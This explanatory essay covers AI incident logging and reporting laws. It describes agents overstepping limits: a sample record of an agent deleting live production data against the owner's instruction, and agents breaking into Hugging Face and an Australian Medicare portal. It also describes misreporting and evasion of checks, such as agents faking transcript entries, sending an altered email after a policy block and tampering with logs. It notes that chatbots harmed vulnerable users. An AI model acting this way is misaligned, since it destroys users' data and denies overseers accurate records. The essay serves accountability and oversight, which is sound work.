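The filter record needs the most detail. In the Raine case, the public can't tell whether the 377 self-harm scores existed while Adam was alive, and a timestamp on each score would settle that. A note of what followed each flag would show whether the software displayed a crisis line, a reviewer read the chat, or nobody acted. Such a note would also have resolved Allan Brooks's question about whether his report had reached anyone at OpenAI.

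Some of these records contain nothing private. Millions of users share the same system prompt, so a company could store each version once and attach only a version number to each reply. It could then keep the prompts for decades without keeping anyone's chats.

### Records for an agent

For an agent, an investigator needs the commands it ran and their outputs, the permissions it held, the approvals it requested and received, the instructions that applied at the time, and the state of the affected system before and after it acted.

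Tool calls and blocked actions are easy to record badly. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent sends a modified version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was getting around the rule.

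An agent's permissions may also differ from what its designers intended. For example, a developer may design an agent to ask before each deletion, and a user may turn off that prompt. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, recommend recording both the agent's intended autonomy and its actual autonomy during the incident. They also recommend recording everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an outdated memory entry at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. An investigator who had only the last few commands would miss the cause.

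Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an approval should come from a system the agent doesn't control and should cover the exact action, such as an email's recipient and attachment. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. The confirmation shows only that something happened in the chat window under that user's account. An approval for a deletion should name the database. Otherwise, an owner who agreed to "clean up unused storage" could appear to have approved the deletion of live data.

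### A sample record of a deletion

In this invented example, an owner asks an agent to fix a login error on the test copy of a booking app. Fifty-two minutes later, the agent deletes the storage volume that holds the live data.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:31 UTC | Agent software and hosting company, separately |
| Model | Exact version and randomness setting | Model provider |
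| Instructions | System prompt, version 7. Owner at 13:10: "Fix the login error on the test copy. Change nothing in production." | Agent software |
| Cuts to the context | At 13:55 the app replaced everything before 13:40 with a summary (text attached) | Agent software |
| Reasoning trace | "This volume belongs to the test copy." | Model provider |
| Command | Delete volume prod-2 | Agent software and hosting company, separately |
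| Result | "Deleted" | Hosting company |
| Access | Token 9, which the owner created to manage web addresses; it allows any action on the account | Hosting company |
| Approval | System required none; agent requested none | Hosting company |
| State before | 48,210 bookings; last backup at 02:00 | Hosting company |
| State after | Volume gone; customer's backups unavailable; off-site copy intact | Hosting company |
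| Recovery, added later | At 19:40, 48,197 bookings back and 13 missing | Hosting company |

This record would settle several disputes like those in the Replit and PocketOS cases:

- **Whether the command destroyed the data:** The Replit agent wrote that the database had looked empty before it ran anything. A count from just before the command would show whether that was true.
- **Whether the owner had forbidden it:** The owner had, but the app removed that message from the context seven minutes before the deletion. The investigator would check whether the summary kept the instruction.
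- **How the agent was able to delete live data:** The owner created the token for another purpose, and the hosting company's system let it do anything. Crane and Railway disagree about very similar facts. The record wouldn't decide who was more at fault.
- **Whether the loss was permanent:** The owner lost 13 bookings, or 0.03%. A journalist writing at 3 p.m. could honestly have reported that everything was gone.

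The record can't show why the model chose the command, but it contains much of what an investigator would need to test an explanation by replay.

Counting records before every command would be slow, so the hosting company could do it only before commands that delete or overwrite data. The log should identify the access token without containing it, because anyone who read the log could otherwise use the token.

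### How the published proposals differ

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, suggests labels that identify agents, real-time monitoring, and activity logs kept by both the company running the agent and the companies whose tools it uses. It presents these as options rather than requirements and argues for more detail where the risk is higher.

Ezell and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed list a year later. They separated what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators. The report would include the exact model version, the tools involved and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component and a history of changes to the system. This lets a company preserve evidence without publishing a customer's messages.

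OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs name and export their logs, may have more practical influence because developers can build its format into their software. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the model's name and an identifier for each response, and makes the chat history opt-in. That default protects privacy, but a developer who follows it may have no record of what the model received. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development" in April 2026. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that standard logs can also look identical even when different people or agents delegated the task.

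Several papers from 2026 focus on who writes the log. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent writes its own account while three separate programs record its tool calls, commands and file changes. Another program then compares the agent's account with these records.

| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A range of options, with more detail for riskier uses | Which fields to require |
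| Ezell and colleagues | A detailed list, and a split between reporting and keeping | How an outsider can tell whether the company's log is complete |
| OpenTelemetry | A shared format that different companies' software can use | The messages themselves, unless a developer switches them on |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Memory, delegation and identity, with advice from 23 experts | Which items to make mandatory |
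| Nian and colleagues | Measures of whether a log can answer an auditor's questions | How to trace responsibility through many agents |
| Zhao | A named writer for each record, and a rule for when the evidence can't decide | Testing, since the worked case is invented |

A company choosing what to log could start with the list from Ezell and colleagues and use Zhao's method to decide who should write each record. Zhao notes that a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, requires a log to include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. In the sample above, a log that met this requirement could include "delete volume" but omit "prod-2".

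### Making later changes visible

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. A chain of hashes makes such changes visible. The codes in this example are much shorter than real ones:

1. The software writes entry 1 and calculates its hash, a3.
2. It writes entry 2 and calculates a hash from the new text together with a3. The result is 7f.
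3. It calculates the hash of entry 3 from the new text together with 7f. The result is c1.
4. It sends c1 to an outside party, such as the hosting company, which stores it with the time.
5. Somebody later changes entry 2. Its text no longer produces 7f, so the check fails. That person could recalculate the later hashes, but the chain would then no longer end in c1.

Step 4 is essential because, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges, someone who controls the whole log can rewrite all of it, and only an outside copy of the latest hash will reveal the change. If the software sends a hash every hour, up to an hour of entries remains unprotected.

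A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, modified a coding agent's software so that it omitted a reply from its log in 14 runs and added an invented sentence to the log in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Software can also leave gaps by accident. When a model sent several commands in one reply, unmodified SWE-agent software rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, 19 of 28 logs lacked commands that the model had sent.

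A second log, written outside the agent's software, solves much of this problem. Dai and colleagues separately recorded the traffic between the software and the model, then compared the two logs. In one set of runs, they caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations this way and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. In an earlier set, the best AI reader with only the agent's log noticed about half of the alterations. In all 16 agent frameworks the researchers audited, only the software running the agent wrote the log. AI models did that audit, but a second company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework with an independently checkable log.

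In the sample record, the hosting company's entries act as the second log. The investigator could use them to find a deletion that the agent's software left out, but would need the model provider's copy of the reasoning trace to detect a false one.

### The cost of keeping everything

Delay and storage are the smaller drawbacks of logging. Nian and colleagues found that checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, or less than two seconds over 200 actions. A million words of text, roughly the length of Brooks's conversation, take up about 6 megabytes.

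Agents produce much more log data than chatbots because they resend their context at every step. If an agent's context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens over 200 steps, saving the whole input each time takes about 20 million tokens of storage, compared with 200,000 for saving only the new text. An investigator can still rebuild each input from the new text if the log also records what the app removed from the context.

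The loss of privacy is a much larger drawback. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts. If a company keeps chats for two years instead of 30 days, a thief who copies the archive gets about 24 times as many. Chan and colleagues warn that records of agents' actions could come to cover almost everything their users do, and that governments or companies could use those records for surveillance. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that an attacker might deliberately cause an incident so that the resulting report reveals confidential information.

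Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. This makes sense for an agent that can spend money, but with chatbots the riskiest conversations are often the most intimate. If OpenAI kept two years of all conversations with signs of suicidal planning, at 1.2 million users a week, the archive would cover about 125 million user-weeks, including repeat users and false alarms.

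There are four main ways to limit these risks while preserving evidence:

| Approach | How it limits the risk | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention with a legal hold, which stops deletion once a lawsuit is likely | Most chats disappear quickly | The family may learn about the chats too late |
| A copy held by the user, with the company's digital signature | The company can delete its own copy, and an altered copy fails the signature check | The user may delete it or die without sharing the password |
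| Sealed storage, which needs two organisations' keys to open | One dishonest employee or stolen key isn't enough | The chats still exist, and a government may demand both keys |
| Access for vetted researchers | Outsiders can measure how common a problem is without publishing chats | A chat can identify its writer even without a name |

Short retention with a legal hold is the simplest option, but the hold can come too late to save the records. Adam Raine's parents sued 137 days after his death, and Laura Reiley learned of her daughter's chats after five months. Both families still had the chats, but a 30-day schedule would normally have erased the company's own safety records by then.

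A combination would work better. The company could normally delete its copies of messages after 30 days but keep system prompts and filter versions permanently. It could sign every export so that users and families can prove the export is genuine. If a user, a relative or the police reported serious harm, the company would move that account's messages, memory and safety records into sealed storage. A filter's score alone wouldn't trigger this, because saving records on that basis would recreate the huge archive of distressed users' records.

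Researchers often need only totals. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party no more records or detail than its purpose requires. To estimate how often ordinary users receive delusional replies, for example, researchers could have the company run their software on a random sample of chats and return only the counts. A few vetted people would still have to read some real chats to check the software's labels.

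The method in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted messages but keeps their hashes, so the hash chain stays intact and anyone can still verify the order of events. The remaining record also needs protection, because it could show that a safety filter flagged someone's message at 3 a.m.

### Keeping the model as well as the log

A replay is possible only while the original model still exists. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the lawsuits, in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the version in the overdose case was "no longer available". This leaves open whether the company has kept the weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model.

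Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old California student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged dangerous drug use. Legal Reader reports that they are asking the court to order the permanent destruction of GPT-4o, award damages, and halt ChatGPT Health until outside reviewers find it safe.

Destroying GPT-4o would ensure that nobody could release it again or steal it. Such an order has some precedent. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But destroying GPT-4o would also make it impossible to replay the conversations. According to Engadget, Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT refused to answer their son's questions about drugs until GPT-4o arrived in 2024. An expert could test this by putting the same questions to GPT-4o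 and its predecessor many times, but only if both models still exist. Other families and OpenAI may want similar tests.

A court could instead bar OpenAI from offering GPT-4o to the public and order it to keep an encrypted copy until the lawsuits end. Experts for both sides could run the model under supervision, and the judge could decide afterwards whether to order its destruction. OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence should already protect the weights for now.

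In November 2025, Anthropic made a broader commitment to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. That makes later replays possible but doesn't guarantee investigators access. Investigators can keep their own copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

To reproduce an incident, a developer has to keep the weights of each version released under the same name, along with the system prompts, the safety filters and the software that handled memory and tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers let investigators use the original version and its software under secure conditions, for example at the company's offices.

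Investigators also need proof that they are testing the same model that produced the reply. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls this model version attestation. A developer could provide much of this proof by hashing the weights on release day, giving the hash to an outside party and recording it with every reply. If the stored weights later produced the same hash, investigators would know that nobody had changed them since release. They would still have to trust the developer's record that those weights produced the reply.

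## Working out which incidents the law requires to be reported

A company can keep a complete record of an incident without disclosing it. Whether the law requires the company to report the incident depends on what kind of product it runs, how large its models are and how much harm occurred.

Two US laws, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and Article 47 of New York's General Business Law, cover companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Three others cover frontier developers (companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations): California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act has one reporting rule for high-risk systems (Article 73) and another for the most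 capable general-purpose models (Article 55).

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline and recipient | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Once a year, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports, on the office's website | Safety duties in force; reports start July 1, 2027 |
| New York companion law | Nobody | None | Nothing | In force |
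| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | At most an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | At most an anonymised annual summary, from 2028 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours, to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | At most an anonymised annual summary, due by January 2029; redacted audits | Starts January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
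| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Up to 15 days, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | No publication required | Formally in force, but with little to apply to |
| EU Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay", to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No publication required | In force |

### What a chatbot operator has to count

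SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The reports do not include information about deaths or the contents of conversations.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it falls when a chatbot refers users to help less often than it should. Suppose users write 1,000 suicidal messages to each of two chatbots, and one refers them to help 900 times and the other 300 times. A reader could conclude from the second operator's lower number that fewer of its users were in danger. SB 243 also counts notifications instead of people, so one user can account for many. It doesn't specify what counts as one referral, and the two sides in the Raine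 case counted referrals differently.

An earlier version of the bill would have required more useful numbers. According to a California Legislature analysis, operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. That version also included regular outside audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators dropped these provisions. Operators still have to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the annual report may contain only the items listed in the law, which don't include those measurements.

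SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Plaintiffs can obtain the chat log through discovery, so a family could learn more by suing than the state learns from the operator's report.

New York's law does not require operators to report incidents. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires them to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. But without reports, the attorney general has to learn about failures from complaints, lawsuits or the press.

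### Thresholds set at catastrophe

The three state laws on frontier developers use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
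- A loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

One injury is enough to require a report if it results from a loss of control, but none of the laws defines "loss of control." If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

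The report can be very short. California and New York require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Illinois requires only the first three. None of these laws requires the developer to attach an action log, name the exact model version, or keep the records for an investigator.

When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and Illinois has a similar rule. Under those two laws, a company would find it harder to delay a report by prolonging its investigation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's shorter deadline one of the law's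 marked departures from California's.

Illinois also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require this. The auditor will check whether the company follows its published safety framework, including its procedures for identifying critical safety incidents, and the company must publish a redacted version of the audit report. The audits could show that a company reports few incidents because it rarely looks for them.

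All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. A journalist couldn't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion to California or decided that no report was necessary, or to obtain the report if there was one. The reporting laws don't require a developer to tell the victim.

### The European rules

Article 73 has a much lower threshold. Serious incidents include deaths, serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The EU's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes ones for hiring, education and migration, but normally not a general chatbot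 that a teenager uses at home.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*, the general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most disruptive incidents. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule would help keep it possible to replay the incident. However, the provider makes the first judgment about causation, so a company that blames a user's misuse might conclude that it has nothing to report.

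The AI Act also contains the only general logging duties among these laws. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have covered the time the Raines took to sue, if the duty had applied to ChatGPT. Article 12 mostly describes the purpose of the logs, not their contents, so a log could comply and still lack the system prompt or the exact model version.

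The EU postponed these logging duties in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in the Act's Chapter III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products such as machinery.

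It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. The European Commission's *Article 73* places it in Chapter IX, outside the postponed Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 did not change. On that reading, Article 73 already applies. But Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply. A lack of Article 73 reports before December 2027 would therefore not show that no incidents occurred.

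Article 55 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the high-risk list. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses that risk. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers must record serious incidents and report relevant information about them, including possible corrective measures.

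The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory should send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. It should update the report every four weeks and finish it within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports include the chain of events, the model involved, and a root-cause analysis that describes the inputs and outputs. This is much closer to what an investigator needs than what the American reports contain. Signatories keep the records for at least five years, but outsiders have no right to read the reports.

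### Four cases under each rule

The table assumes that every rule is fully in force, that the company is covered, and that the incident happened where the rule applies. The answers are readings of the legal texts, which courts have hardly begun to interpret.

| Rule | A teenager's suicide after chatbot use | An adult's delusional spiral | A deleted company database | Agents breaking into another company |
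|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No report on the death; any crisis referrals join the annual total | No, unless the chatbot issued a referral | No | No |
| New York companion law | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not | No | No | Possibly, if the agents also deceived their developer |
| EU Article 73 | Not for a general chatbot | Not for a general chatbot | Only if the agent was part of a high-risk system | Only if the agents were part of a high-risk system |
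| EU Article 55, with the Code | Probably, within 10 days, if the model's role is reasonably likely | Possibly, within 15 days, if the harm to health is serious | Possibly, within 15 days, if the loss is serious | Probably, within 5 days, if the harm makes it a serious incident |

Neither of the two kinds of American law is likely to require a report of a teenager's suicide. The companion laws address this danger but don't require companies to report any deaths. The frontier laws do require reports, but a single death counts only if it follows a loss of control or misuse of the model's weights. A chatbot that wrote harmful replies while running normally probably wouldn't meet either condition. A family's lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a model that ignores its own safety rules, though this would stretch the phrase considerably.

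A delusional spiral usually causes no bodily injury, so the frontier laws don't cover it, but the Code of Practice includes serious harm to mental health. The 15-day reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, and most users never write to the company. Allan Brooks did write, and an email like his should prompt the company to assess the incident, even if the support desk treats it as a complaint about a wrong answer.

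The $1 billion threshold is one reason the law may not require a report of a deleted database. Another is that the company that sells the agent or hosts the data has no duty under the frontier laws unless it has also trained a very large model. That company often has the best records. In the PocketOS case, a report from Anthropic alone might have lacked Railway's record of the deletion. In the EU, nobody has tested whether losing data that the host later restores counts as serious harm to property.

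The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to a reportable incident under the American laws. Nobody has shown that it caused an injury or $1 billion in damage, so whether it qualifies depends on the agents' deception. Some agents faked parts of their transcripts during a test. The laws make an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but it may not apply because this one was designed to measure hacking skill. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

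If the intrusion did qualify, the deadlines can be roughly estimated by counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked it to its own agents. A 72-hour limit would have expired on July 23, the Code's five-day limit on July 25 and California's 15-day limit on August 4. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The European duty is also uncertain because it applies to models on the EU market, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. The American laws cover internal models too.

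### A voluntary disclosure in Australia

When no law requires a report, the company chooses whether and when to disclose. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on September 10. A hearing followed in October.

Going by the months alone, between 32 and 91 days passed before OpenAI discovered the access. A company that kept its agents' action logs for only 30 days would have erased the relevant ones before anybody knew to look for them. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to notify the government. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it discovered the access on or after August 26, and it would have missed a 72-hour deadline in any case.

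California's deadline is only a point of comparison here. Access to a website without mass harm or injury would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency office, not the Australian government. Australia has its own data breach law, but it mainly places duties on the organisation that holds the personal information. An organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, so OpenAI's notice mattered.

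OpenAI deserves credit for telling the government about an embarrassing incident. But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses how the incident is first described, and officials have to base their questions on that description. At a hearing, the most useful questions would be which day in August an employee first saw evidence of the access, what that person saw, and who decided to wait until September. The portal's access records could then provide a second source, if the operator still has them.

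We also can't tell from one disclosed case how many others companies have kept private. If one developer reports five incidents and another reports none, the first company's agents may be more dangerous, or it may monitor them better. When reporting is voluntary, the company that searches hardest for problems can therefore end up with the worst reputation.

### What aviation and medicine do differently

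American aviation handles reports of near misses separately from accidents. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to a confidential system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

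The arrangement works partly because NASA has no power to fine pilots or take away their licences. AI engineers have no equivalent for ordinary near misses. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believe they are revealing a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who sees an agent nearly delete a customer's database would seldom be protected.

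A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, using the flight recorders that airliners must carry. Federal law bars lawyers from using the board's accident reports in a suit for damages, though they can still seek the underlying facts. The board can therefore publish its view of the cause without deciding who owes damages.

Medicine is a better comparison for chatbots because millions of people use a drug, as they do a chatbot, and a few come to harm for reasons that are hard to separate. Drug manufacturers generally have to report serious and unexpected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, even without proof that the drug was the cause. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the data but warns that the reports don't establish that a drug caused the harm or show how often such harm occurs.

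The FDA's database has much the same biases as the AI incident databases, with missing cases, duplicates and more reports after publicity. Reports also often increase when a drug is new. The database doesn't show how many people use each product, so analysts try to compensate by comparing the mix of complaints about different products. They calculate the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of one product's reports that mention a given harm, divided by the same share for other products.

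Suppose an AI regulator received 400 reports about one chatbot, 40 of them about delusions, and 2,000 about other chatbots, 100 of them about delusions. The ratio is:

(40 / 400) / (100 / 2,000) = 2

A newspaper then describes a delusional spiral involving the first chatbot, and 60 more of its users report delusions they had months earlier. The ratio rises to 4.3 ((100 / 460) / 0.05), although the chatbot has not changed. A regulator would treat such a result as a reason to investigate, not as a measurement of risk. Unlike the people who run news-based incident databases, the regulator could ask the company for the logs behind each report.

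### The case for and against wider duties

The main argument for wider reporting duties is that companies hold records nobody else can see. In passing SB 53, the California Legislature found that voluntary reporting by developers had not been consistent or sufficient. A common duty would also keep a careful company from looking worse than its competitors because it alone reports incidents. SB 53 applies this reasoning to catastrophes, but it applies at least as well to suicides and deleted databases, which have already happened.

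Companies worry about liability because plaintiffs could use a prompt, candid report as an admission. Lawyers might therefore advise their clients to write as little as possible or to decide that an incident doesn't qualify. The RAISE Act partly addresses this by preserving a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the governor as having sought to "dampen the sting of liability". Lawmakers could go further and keep the report itself out of damages suits, as in aviation. They should not extend that protection to the chat logs and action logs, because families would lose their best evidence and might never see the report.

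SB 53 exempts its reports from disclosure because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That makes sense for a report describing a flaw that attackers could still use, but it's a weaker reason to withhold a report that an agent deleted a database six months ago and the host restored it.

Removing the name from a report on a suicide may not be enough to hide who the person was. The date, the person's age and a few quoted words could identify a teenager to everyone at their school. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish only the year, an age range, the type of failure and whether anyone had checked the full log. The public would still learn more from this than from SB 243's count of referrals.

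Over-reporting is a serious risk if companies must report worrying conversations instead of outcomes such as deaths. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million users a week have conversations with signs of suicidal planning. Human review at ten minutes per user would take 200,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 5,000 people. A California bill proposed human review for a narrower set of cases. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the chatbot would have to stop replying after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed it. A long wait could leave a person in danger without a reply. Requiring companies to report the deaths and hospital admissions that families, doctors or police tell them about would produce far fewer reports and more useful ones.

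The definition of a covered product also affects the burden. The same analysis quotes a broadband trade group that considers California's definition of a companion chatbot too broad and prefers New York's. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*, New York's definition requires a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. This excludes many simple products, but a company might also avoid the law by arguing that a general assistant like ChatGPT seldom asks such questions unprompted, even though people confide in it.

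A limit based on the size of the model is a poor way to make reporting deleted data easier for small companies, because it exempts a firm of any size that builds an agent on somebody else's model. It would be better to base the limit on the severity of the loss and use a short form for the first notice. The firm could copy the main facts from its own log of the deletion, then correct the notice once it knew whether the data had been recovered.
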